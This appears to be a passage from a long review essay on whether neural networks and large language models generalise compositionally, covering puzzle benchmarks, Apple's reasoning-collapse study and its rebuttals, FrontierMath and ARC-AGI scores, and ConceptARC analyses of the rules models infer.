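Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, examined the 200 puzzles that Lake and Baroni had set aside to check the network during training. They found that 179 of them had the same combination of rules as a training puzzle, if the specific words and colours were ignored. The network could therefore score well on these puzzles partly by recognising a familiar set of rules and working out how the words and colours fit it.

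They also asked the network for ten answers to each test instruction. On its three worst puzzles out of 200, it was right 41%, 52% and 54% of the time, compared with an average of about 95% on the whole set. Woydt and colleagues also used the version that had learned to imitate human mistakes, so some of its errors were by design.

This doesn't explain the errors in the worst puzzle, where the network kept treating the word for "twice" as if it meant "thrice". The word appeared in only one study example, in which a colour followed by the words for "thrice" and "twice" produced six circles. If both words had meant "thrice", there would have been nine. The network had been given enough evidence to rule out "thrice", but it had no way to go back and check its interpretation against that evidence.

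Woydt and colleagues blame the training method, which rewards a single immediate answer. They argue that a system should propose a rule, check it against the examples and correct it if it doesn't fit. They also distinguish consistent mistakes from erratic ones. Someone who always groups words in the same unintended way has made one wrong assumption, which a single correction can fix. If a system groups the same words differently depending on the colours, nobody knows what to correct, so erratic mistakes are worse for a user even if both kinds are equally common.

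### From small networks to large models

These experiments count against the view that systematic behaviour needs built-in rules over variables. A standard transformer with no such rules improved its accuracy on combinations with "jump" from 0.73% to 99.78%, and the only important change was in what it was trained on. Large language models use the same basic design, and their training text is far more varied than 100,000 colour puzzles, so they may well have acquired similar abilities on a larger scale.

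Large models may not share the small network's particular failures. That network knew eight words and six colours, could produce at most eight circles, and had to answer at once. A large model can usually write out intermediate steps, test a rule against the examples, or write a short program that repeats something nine times. Woydt and colleagues describe the recent training of language models to reason as an important advance towards the checking they recommend.

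GPT-4's 58% is weak evidence about large models for the same reason. Lake and Baroni asked it for only the outputs. When they asked the questions one at a time, they limited each answer to 32 tokens, which left little room for reasoning. They thought better prompts or later models might do better, and GPT-4 is now more than three years old.

Their result shows that irrelevant details can affect a model's performance. Shuffling the examples cut GPT-4's score from 58% to 14%, but improved the small network's score on the string that Goodale and Mascarenhas studied. Shuffling changed neither the rules nor the examples themselves, so a system that had worked out the rules would have done equally well in any order. Anyone testing a large model can check for this sensitivity by changing names, colours or the order of the examples and looking at the worst results as well as the average. An average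 over all six colours would have hidden how badly the small network did with yellow.

With most large models, testers don't know what the training covered. Goodale and Mascarenhas knew that the training limits were two and eight, so they could test one and nine. SCAN and COGS have also been online for years, so a model's training text may include them and their answers. A newly invented language avoids that problem, but the model may still have seen thousands of similar puzzles, and a high score doesn't show which test items went beyond its training.

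## Larger models, longer problems

The networks that failed on SCAN and COGS were tiny by current standards, so larger networks with more training data might avoid these failures. Early tests of this had mixed results. *-CFQ* reports that extra data kept reducing errors on new combinations, but that these combinations remained difficult at every training set size. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a study by Qiu and colleagues in which, after further training on the task, larger language models generally did no better than smaller ones on new combinations, and sometimes did worse. Larger models did do better when they were instead given examples in their input, but smaller models with further training still beat them.

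More recent experiments suggest that the amount of data matters less than which combinations it contains.

### When a network can learn to recombine

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, trained plain networks with no built-in way to keep the parts of a task separate. Each task combined a few "modules" from a fixed set. A module is a grid of weights, and multiplying each chosen grid by a strength and adding the results gives a small network. The trained network had to produce the same output as that small network for any input. With 16 modules, three per task and six possible strengths for each, there are about 121,000 tasks. The researchers trained the networks on some of the tasks and tested them on the rest.

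They scored the results with R², a measure on which 1 means the predictions are exactly right and 0 means they are no better than always guessing the average. With enough training tasks and a large enough network, scores on the unseen tasks were between 0.95 and 1.00. This held for six ways of telling the network which task to do, including an instruction in words and a set of worked examples.

Redhardt and colleagues partly explain why size helped, even though a larger network also has more room to memorise. Going from 16 modules to 32 raises the number of three-module combinations from 560 to 4,960, and a network that memorised every task would have to grow accordingly. They prove that a network that captures how the modules combine only has to grow in proportion to the number of modules. The proof shows that such a network exists, but not that training will find it.

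Success also depended on what the training tasks contained. The networks could not learn a module that never appeared, and they did worse if some modules had appeared only with each other. Such data fit more than one answer, as Marcus's even numbers did. Someone who knows only that A + B = 5 and C + D = 9 can't work out A + C. Accuracy fell noticeably when a few modules were rare, but not when a few were unusually common. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about images, where the diversity of the data mattered more than the amount.

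Defenders of neural networks can cite these results because an ordinary network learned to recombine parts without any built-in structure. Critics can point out that the researchers knew what the modules were and could make sure the training data covered them. Redhardt and colleagues acknowledge that the structure underlying real-world data is mostly unknown. A hospital, for example, can't list the "modules" of its patients' records, so it can't check whether any were rare in training.

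### New sequences of familiar steps

Redhardt's modules add together, so their order doesn't matter, but in computer programs and plans order usually does matter. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) gave small transformers a string of letters and a sequence of functions to apply to it. In one dataset, each of six functions replaced every letter with another according to a fixed random table. If one table turns A into Q and another turns Q into D, applying them in that order turns A into D. The researchers trained the transformers on 80% of the possible function sequences and tested them on the rest.

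Some of the networks, called "direct", learned only from final answers. They got at least 90% of new strings right when the sequence of functions was familiar, but scored 0% on new sequences, even with only two functions to apply. Networks of the same design that had learned to write out the result of each function were almost always right.

Direct networks did much better with a second set of functions, such as sorting the letters or picking out the most common one. This seems to be because different sequences of these functions can do the same thing. Sorting a string and then taking its most common letter gives the same answer as doing them in the opposite order, so a network that has practised one sequence has in effect practised the other. Pruthi and colleagues varied how many test sequences had an equivalent in the training data.

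| Test sequences with an equivalent in training | Accuracy of direct networks |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 70% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 78.2% |

Their definition of "equivalent" was broad, requiring two sequences to give the same output for just 1% of inputs. When the researchers raised the threshold to 95%, direct networks scored 84% on sequences that had no equivalent in training under the stricter definition. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to weaker overlaps that the stricter definition misses. That may be right, but a network that benefits from partial overlaps may be doing more than recognising a function it has practised. The score of 0% with the random tables is more clear-cut, because no two sequences there did the same thing.

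Pruthi and colleagues also examined module coverage, meaning whether each function had appeared in each position during training. For a given position, they measured the mismatch between test and training as

D = Σ p_test × ln(p_test / p_train),

adding up over all the functions. Suppose two functions each come first in half of the test sequences. If the same was true in training, D is 0. If one came first 90% of the time in training and the other 10%, D is about 0.51, and if one never came first, D is infinite. Accuracy fell steadily as the mismatch grew, even for the networks that wrote out their steps. Those networks also did well only on sequences about as long as the ones they had trained on.

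The researchers found a similar pattern when Llama 3 8B, a pretrained language model, predicted the output of programs. Further training helped a lot if it included other programs that did the same job, but otherwise helped very little. They don't claim that this overlap was the only cause, because they could not control how real programs were built.

Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, looked for a test that doesn't require knowing which combinations a large model has already seen. They showed models all 16 cases of a puzzle in which each letter of a four-letter string determined four cells of a grid, then asked for a program that reproduced the cases. A score of 100 meant the program handled each letter separately, and 0 meant it did no better than listing the cases. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 95.7 when each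 letter controlled one row of the grid, but 0.7 when the four cells were scattered at random. Its programs for the scattered version almost always gave the right grids, so checking only the outputs would not have revealed that the model had missed the rule. Newer models may do better, since o3-mini dates from early 2025.

### Practising on longer problems

In 2023, Dziri and colleagues reported in *Faith and Fate* that GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. They argued that transformers match pieces of a calculation to pieces they have seen in training, and that errors build up as the calculation gets longer. Since then, developers have trained models to write out much longer reasoning, and researchers have found ways to get models to solve arithmetic problems much longer than those in the original training data.

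*Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Brenden Lake, describes one such method. The researchers started with a small transformer that could add numbers of three to seven digits. A program then combined the network's own answers to short sums into longer sums. For example, 11 + 22 = 33 and 33 + 44 = 77 become 1133 + 2244 = 3377. The researchers trained the network on these longer sums and repeated the process. After eight rounds, the network could add numbers of up to 23 digits.

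Joining answers in this way fails when a digit has to be carried from one block to the next. From 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105, the program would give 33105 as the sum of 1160 and 2245, when the correct answer is 3405. Training on such mistakes eventually undid the progress. When Shin and colleagues filtered them out, the network improved again. It could even solve sums with a carry between blocks, although the filter had removed every such sum from the training data. It had presumably learned to carry within blocks and applied this in new positions.

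This worked less well when the task was to find the longest run of a repeated symbol. Joining 01111 and 11200 creates a run of six 1s, but the program only compared the runs in the two halves and answered four. Filtering removed these errors, but left no correct examples of runs that continued across the join. The network's overall accuracy was high, but it got almost none of these cases right when the run was three symbols longer than any in either half.

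In a third task, finding a route through a series of rooms, accuracy on longer routes depended heavily on accuracy on single rooms. A network that solved 99.4% of single rooms averaged 80.9% on routes through two to 13 rooms, while one that solved 79.9% of single rooms averaged only 19.4%.

### Apple's puzzles

Researchers at Apple started a much more public argument about length in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models that write a long chain of thought before they answer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They suspected that some models had already seen the standard mathematics tests, so they used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the basic rules:

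- **Tower of Hanoi:** the puzzle from the Tufts robot experiment, with discs on pegs instead of blocks on platforms.
- **Checker Jumping:** swap red and blue checkers along a line with one empty space.
- **River Crossing:** take actors and their agents across a river in a small boat, without leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

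Accuracy on every puzzle fell to roughly zero once the puzzle passed a certain size. Models without a chain of thought did as well or better on small puzzles, reasoning models did better on medium ones, and neither could solve the large ones. As puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models began to write less, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution procedure for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping made little difference.

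The number of moves doesn't fully explain the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves. But it failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11, and usually made an illegal move after about four. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training. If so, this failure has as much to do with gaps in the training data as with the number of moves.

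### The joke and the serious replies

A rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), soon went viral. Lawsen credited Claude Opus with most of the writing and later said he had meant it as "obvious satire" (quoted in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, reported that it contained several mathematical errors. But some of the rebuttal's objections were sound.

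The critique was right that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people. Apple's researchers had counted the models' answers to these impossible puzzles as failures. They removed the puzzles from a revised version of their paper and noted that most models had already failed with three pairs.

The objection about output limits is only partly right. If each move takes about 10 tokens, a full solution takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 discs and 82,000 for 13. The models had a limit of 64,000, so they could not have written the full solution for 13. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 discs. However, the models began to fail at seven or eight discs, and eight discs take only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen admits this and suggests that the models cut their answers short. That could explain an unfinished list of moves, but not an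 illegal move near the beginning. With eight discs, the first mistake typically came at around move 40 of 255.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 discs, and reported very high accuracy in a small number of trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are well known and probably in the training data. Writing one therefore doesn't show that a model can work through the puzzle itself.

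AI researcher Lawrence Chan made a more serious objection. The news site The Decoder quotes him asking why anyone should judge a language model on its own when products like ChatGPT also give it tools for running code and searching the web. Apple's researchers answer that they wanted to test reasoning, and that a model that can't follow steps reliably may not use tools reliably either. Chan's question matters more to someone deciding whether to use a product, since the software around the model can keep track of the discs, but Apple's test is more informative about whether the network has learned to apply the rule. In *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, Chan also places the paper in a long line of work on the limits of language models, and says many of the problems that work found seem to have eased as models grew.

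### Slips or a missing rule

As with the Tufts robot, a model's chance of a perfect run is its accuracy per move raised to the power of the number of moves, if its errors are independent and it never corrects them.

| Discs | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0% | 2% | 66% |

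At 99.9% accuracy per move, a model would solve most puzzles with seven discs but hardly any with 12. Its accuracy on each move would be the same, but the drop in solved puzzles would look like a collapse, and one might conclude that the model had never learned the rule.

The same calculation can be reversed to find how many moves a model can make before its chance of a perfect run falls to a given level. If it gets each move right with probability *p*, that chance falls to *s* after H = ln *s* / ln *p* moves. For a 50% chance of success, H is about 69 moves at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this to argue that small gains in single-step accuracy, which look unimpressive on short tests, can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete. It adds that real models' accuracy changes over the course of a task, and that they sometimes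 correct their mistakes.

Apple's results don't fit a constant error rate per move. If the first mistake with eight discs usually comes at around move 40, the model is wrong about once in 40 moves. At that rate it would solve only about half of the five-disc puzzles, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them. The same model got through more than 100 moves with 10 discs but fewer than 50 with 12. With a constant error rate, a mistake in the first 50 moves would be equally likely in both puzzles.

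Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether randomness in word choice caused the collapse. When they set DeepSeek-R1 to always pick the most probable next token, it failed at eight discs. With the usual randomness, it solved 18.2% of the eight-disc puzzles and failed completely only at nine, so randomness was not the cause. These results don't prove that the models lacked the rule, because errors in tracking the discs' positions could also explain the failures.

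A better test would take positions from every stage of a large puzzle and ask the model for only the next move, several times for each position. If the errors are slips, they should be rare and vary between attempts. If the model is missing part of the rule, it should keep failing on the same kinds of position.

Taking the majority of three answers would make the difference even clearer. If each answer is wrong 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, at least two of the three will be wrong only about 0.0003% of the time. The chance of solving 12 discs would then rise from 2% to about 99%. But if the model lacks the rule, voting won't help, because all three answers will tend to contain the same mistake.

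### New problems in mathematics

The models in Apple's study are now several generations old, and the clearest progress since then has been in mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that the best score on Tier 4 was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has now scored 97.6%. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The two scores come from slightly different sets of problems, because Epoch released a new version in June 2026 to correct errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

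This score is hard to reconcile with the idea that long reasoning is bound to fail because errors build up. If each problem took 1,000 steps and any uncorrected mistake spoiled the answer, the model could make only about one uncorrected mistake in every 41,000 steps to score 97.6%. It must therefore be extremely accurate, correct most of its mistakes, or leave long calculations to a program.

Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". As a forecast about mathematics, this has turned out to be wrong. Any prediction that language models would only solve problems close to ones they had seen has also turned out to be wrong, unless "close" includes research problems that merely use familiar methods. Applying familiar methods to a new problem is itself a kind of compositional generalisation.

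A high score in mathematics leaves some of the critics' other claims unsettled. In an essay about the Apple paper, Marcus wrote that language models are no substitute for good conventional algorithms, and that they are not a direct route to a general intelligence that could transform society for the good. The score also doesn't show how reliably Astra would move 12 discs without tools.

A model can't have copied a proof of a previously unproved result, so such proofs are better evidence of novelty than test scores. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026), many of them come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. We don't know how many attempts failed, so we can't infer much from the total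 about how often the model succeeds. OpenAI warns that results without a Lean proof could contain errors, so mathematicians still have to check those themselves.

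## Grid puzzles and analogies: which abstractions do models form?

If a program has checked a proof, the proof is correct no matter how the model arrived at it. Nobody can check most answers this way, so it matters whether the model used a concept that will also work on new cases. The classifier that told oranges from avocados by colour scored extremely well but failed on an unripe orange.

To study which abstractions models form, researchers have used small puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. The designers know which concept each puzzle is about, so they can compare that concept with the rule a model gives.

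### How an ARC puzzle works

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and one rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to apply this rule to a new grid, and the answer counts only if every cell is right. Models usually receive the grids as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour.

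*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes a puzzle much like the simplified one below, which starts with three coloured objects on a black background. A real puzzle would have more than one example.

| Grid | Top object | Middle object | Bottom object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example: before | red, two cells | green, three cells | blue, one cell |
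| Example: after | gone | still there | gone |
| Test: before | yellow, three cells | pink, one cell | light blue, two cells |
| Answer if the rule is about position | gone | still there | gone |
| Answer if the rule is about size | still there | gone | gone |

In the example, the red object at the top and the blue one at the bottom disappear, and the green one stays. The intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. But those two are also the smallest, so "remove the two smallest objects" fits the example equally well. The two rules give different answers on the test grid, because its smallest object is in the middle.

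Chollet wanted a test that a system could not pass by memorising answers. Each puzzle has its own rule, with only a few examples to learn it from, and he kept 200 of the original 1,000 puzzles private. The puzzles draw on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that the world contains separate, countable objects, which Chollet believed to be close to what people are born with. They require no facts or vocabulary.

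### How the scores rose

The ARC Prize Foundation now runs the tests. It reports top scores only on unpublished puzzles, to reduce the risk that a model has seen them in training. It also verifies scores itself because, it says, companies' own figures often come from different puzzles or prompts.

The best program in the foundation's 2024 competition solved about 54% of the hidden puzzles, short of the 85% needed for the $600,000 grand prize. Soon afterwards, a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on another hidden set. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

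The foundation had meanwhile released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, on which the best models scored about 3% in May 2025. ARC Prize reported 37.6% for the best verified commercial model in December 2025, and Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July 2026.

The human scores that usually accompany these figures are easy to misread. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2, which means that at least two of the two to ten people who tried each puzzle solved it, not that a typical person solves them all. On the original ARC, two testers scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles, while average human accuracy on the somewhat easier public ones was 64%.

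ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with simple games that come without instructions. The player has to act to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The best score at launch was about 0.5%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The model scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories.

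The difference between the two results has more to do with memory than with forming concepts. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder attributes that model's official score of 7.8% to a harness that discarded its reasoning after each action. A person who forgot their reasons after every move would also do badly, however good their ideas were. Many news reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, The Next Web points out that these scores come from different harnesses and admits to making the same mistake in its own coverage.

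The standard harness gives the fairer comparison between models. By November, the best score with a minimal harness had reached the 81.2% mentioned earlier.

Astra also learned the games quickly. With its reasoning preserved, it needed fewer actions on 96% of the levels than the median human player who completed them. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions even once AI systems could finish the games. The model also invented a shorthand for each game in its notes. One note reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", which means "extend the colour 8 mechanism to three units and retract the colour 10 mechanism to two". A network that writes such notes is using explicit symbols, whatever its internal representations are like.

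The games were new to the models, so these scores are strong evidence against the view that models can only repeat what they have seen. However, the models may have seen games of the same general kind. Anthropic has not explained Opus 5's improvement on ARC-AGI-3, and The Decoder suggests that targeted training may account for part of it. Such training would be a form of meta-learning, so the skill might not extend far beyond similar games. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is a general intelligence, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

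### Right answers from the wrong rule

A high ARC score also doesn't show which rules the model used. Beger and colleagues, including the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, examined this with ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles in the same format. It has 480 test grids, 30 for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different".

The researchers gave the puzzles to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and asked each model to write down its rule along with its answer. They compared the results with earlier data from people, who had seen the puzzles as images. Given the puzzles as text, o3 solved 77% of them without tools and 76% when it could run Python code, compared with 73% for people.

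The researchers then sorted the rules by hand. An "intended" rule used the concept the puzzle was about. An "unintended" rule fitted all the examples without using that concept, and a wrong rule didn't fit the examples. The table covers only correct answers, and the models had access to Python.

| Solver | Puzzles solved | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Could not classify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
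| o3, text | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People, images | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. Without Python, o3's figure was 32%.

In the puzzle about removing the top and bottom objects, Gemini proposed sorting the objects by size, using the colour's number to break ties, and removing the first two. This rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. Another puzzle required finding the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude looked for the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This often works, because the shapes above hide part of the bottom one, but it would fail if a shape on top were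 thin or hollow.

One could reply that a rule that gives the right answer is good enough. The data on o3's wrong answers suggest otherwise. Of its 480 answers, 363 were right and 117 were wrong. Applying the researchers' percentages to each group gives roughly these numbers:

| o3's rule | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 264 | 11 | 96% |
| Unintended, but fits the examples | 76 | 61 | 55% |

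Both kinds of rule fitted every example the model had seen. On the new grid, the intended rules nearly always led to the right answer, while the unintended ones failed almost half the time. Some of this gap may arise because harder puzzles lead to both unintended rules and mistakes. Still, we would expect such a gap if the unintended rules were shortcuts.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

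The human data are the weakest part of the comparison. Beger and colleagues could not classify nearly a fifth of the rules behind people's correct answers, because those rules were unclear or missing. If all of them had been unintended, the human figure would be 26% instead of 7%, about the same as o3's. That is unlikely, and excluding the unclassified rules gives 9%, but the real gap could be smaller than the reported one. People's rules for wrong answers are missing, so nobody can repeat the calculation above for people.

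People also saw the puzzles as pictures, whereas models given the text version received rows of digits. Nobody has tested whether people would take similar shortcuts if they were given the digits. Beger and colleagues accept this, and say they dispute only the assumption that a high score on the text version shows humanlike abstraction.

The rule a model writes may not be how it found its answer, but it is a reasonable guide, because it matched the answer grid in over 90% of cases, including when both were wrong. When the researchers ran 48 of the test grids three times, a model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases. The share of rules in each category hardly changed between runs, so these shares are more trustworthy than any single example.

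All three models date from the first half of 2025, and the researchers didn't use the highest reasoning settings. Later models solve far more ARC puzzles, which may be partly because they find better rules, but the scores don't measure that.

### When the score is too low

The same study found the opposite problem when the models received images. Their scores fell sharply, but they often wrote down the intended rule even when they failed to produce the right grid.

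| Model, images, with Python | Puzzles solved | Puzzles with the intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8% | 23.5% |

Many of the errors came from misreading the image, such as getting the size of the grid wrong or placing an object slightly out of position. o3 solved 5.6% of the puzzles without Python and 29.2% when it could use Python to process the image, which fits the idea that much of the difficulty was in reading the grid.

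The official marking method counted answers as wrong when Claude put brackets around the rows or separated them with the wrong character. Accepting these formats would have raised Claude's score on the text version, without Python, from 60.2% to 72.5%, practically the same as people's. Firestone's recommendation to remove such obstacles is easy to follow here, because the answers only need to be marked again.

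### Digits that were supposed to mean nothing

The digits in the text version are arbitrary labels for colours, such as 1 for blue and 2 for red, but the models often treated them as quantities. In one puzzle about "above and below", the out-of-place colour happened to have the higher number in both examples. o3 therefore wrote a rule about the largest number in the grid, a mistake that someone looking at the coloured version could not have made.

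In a preliminary experiment in their appendix, Beger and colleagues replaced the digits with symbols such as "!", "?" and "&" and tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, on the public ARC puzzles. They ran each version twice.

| Puzzles | With digits | With symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

A solver that understood the puzzles would have scored just as well, since the grids were otherwise identical. Beger and colleagues conclude that training on ARC puzzles has overfitted such models to the usual digits. If so, the models' scores overstate how well they handle new puzzles in general.

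That explanation may be right, but another is possible, because models have much more practice at reasoning about digits than about rows of punctuation marks, whether or not they have trained on ARC. Keeping the digits but changing which colour each one stands for would help separate the two explanations. The model also kept most of its ability on ARC-AGI-1, still solving about 65% of the puzzles with symbols it had probably never seen in this role, a result that both sides can cite as support.

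### Ten tests of the same rule

A model that relies on a shortcut has a good chance of passing a puzzle with only one test grid. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, therefore built a program that generates puzzles with any number of grids. The program combines a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action. For example, it might place red squares around and inside a yellow frame, select those inside and turn them green. Selecting the squares above the frame instead gives a puzzle about a different concept.

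The researchers used this program to make ConceptARC-100, which has 100 new puzzles for each of the 16 concepts. Each puzzle has three examples and ten test grids. They checked every puzzle by hand and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous.

Qwen3.5-27B, the best open model tested, got 63.5% of the test grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93.2% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23.2%.

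If the model either knew a puzzle's rule and applied it without error or didn't know it at all, it would solve all ten grids in 63.5% of the puzzles and none in the rest. If it instead had an independent 63.5% chance of solving each grid, it would solve all ten in only about 1% of the puzzles (0.635¹⁰ ≈ 0.01). The actual result lies between these extremes. The model seems to have mastered some rules, but in 70% of the puzzles it got some grids right and others wrong.

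Some of those mixed results may come from copying errors rather than partial rules. A solver that knew the right rule but had a 10% chance of miscopying each grid would complete all ten correctly only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Testing the same grid repeatedly would help tell these errors from partial rules, as it would with the Tower of Hanoi. Faulty puzzles are unlikely to be the main cause, because for 68.9% of the puzzles, at least one of the models tested solved each of the ten grids.

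Performance also depended on the concept:

| Concept | Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Centre | 83.3% |
| Above and below | 73.4% |
| Order | 40.3% |
| Same and different | 36.3% |
| Count | 33.3% |

The model did well when the rule concerned an object's position, and much worse when it had to compare objects. The critics have long considered "same and different" a basic relation, but the model applied it unreliably. The infants in Marcus's study picked up this relation after two minutes of listening. The comparison is loose, because the infants only had to notice whether syllables matched, whereas these puzzles may require comparing the shape or internal pattern of several objects and then drawing the result.

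The reasoning models averaged 54.4% on the original ConceptARC and 31.2% on the new puzzles. The original has been public since 2023, so the models may have trained on it. The new puzzles may also be harder. In the new counting puzzles, for instance, the solver usually had to draw the count as stripes over the existing grid, unlike in the original puzzles.

Mondorf and colleagues also tested whether the shortage of examples caused the poor results. They trained a small network from scratch on the three examples of every puzzle, and it got 17.6% of the test grids right. When they trained it again with 24 examples per puzzle, it got 77.4% right and solved all ten grids in 58.3% of the puzzles, more than any of the large models. The additional examples presumably ruled out many of the accidental patterns. So a network can learn these rules from enough varied examples, but the puzzles are meant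 to test whether it can learn them from three.

### Puzzles grouped by operation

Mondorf and colleagues also looked for abstractions inside the models. After Qwen3.5-27B had read a puzzle's three examples, they recorded the vector it used to represent the text so far. They averaged this vector over eight different sets of examples for the same puzzle to reduce the influence of the details of particular grids.

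They then compared puzzles in threes. For example, objects inside a frame move left in one puzzle, objects above a line move left in a second, and objects inside a frame change colour in a third. The first puzzle's vector should be closer to the second's if the model groups puzzles by action, and closer to the third's if it groups them by concept. The researchers calculated how often puzzles that shared a feature were closer together than puzzles that did not, where 50% is chance.

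| Shared feature | How often the matching puzzles were closer |
|---|---|
| Action, such as moving or recolouring | 73.4% |
| Concept, such as inside and outside | 64.5% |
| Layout of the grid | 62.5% |
| Way of selecting objects | 57.7% |

These figures come from the layer of the network where grouping by action was strongest. Puzzles with the same action might simply look alike, so the researchers repeated the calculation using only puzzles with similar grids. The figure for actions fell slightly, to 71.6%. Measuring the visual features directly, without the model's vectors, gave only 60%.

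The model had therefore formed something like an abstraction, since it represented "move" or "recolour" similarly across puzzles that differed in other ways. This is hard to reconcile with the view that such models only match surface features. However, it was not mainly the kind of abstraction that ConceptARC's designers had in mind. The model grouped puzzles most weakly by how objects were selected, and Gemini also selected the wrong objects when it removed the smallest ones instead of the top and bottom ones. That may be a coincidence, because the studies tested different models.

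Mondorf and colleagues caution that their evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show that the model uses this grouping to solve the puzzles. One could test this by shifting a puzzle's vector towards the "recolour" group and checking whether the model starts to recolour objects instead of moving them.

### Analogies between strings of letters

In the 1980s, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed an even simpler way to study abstraction. If "abc" changes to "abd", what should "ijk" change to? Most people would answer "ijl", replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. The rule "replace the last letter with d" also fits the example, but it gives "ijd".

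Some of these problems have no obvious answer. If "abc" changes to "abd", it is unclear how "xyz" should change, because no letter follows z. Chen, Wang and Wang (2026) explain one attractive solution in *ARCANA*. "Abc" is at the start of the alphabet and "xyz" is at the end, which suggests reversing the rule and replacing the first letter with the one before it, to get "wyz". Chen and colleagues also made 200 grid puzzles, inspired by ARC-AGI-2 but based on distant analogies, such as ice that melts where it touches hot water.

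They report that people did better than language models on these puzzles. But where several rules fitted the examples, they deliberately chose the one that seemed most natural to people, so the standard favours people. That is reasonable if one wants a system that understands what people mean, but less useful for finding out whether a model can form abstractions at all. People don't always see the intended analogy either. Only one of six participants solved a puzzle based on Kepler's second law, by which a line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times.

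In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that GPT-3 matched people's accuracy on letter-string problems, even though nobody had trained it specifically to solve them. But its training text must have contained the alphabet in its normal order many times, so critics wondered how much the result depended on seeing that order so often.

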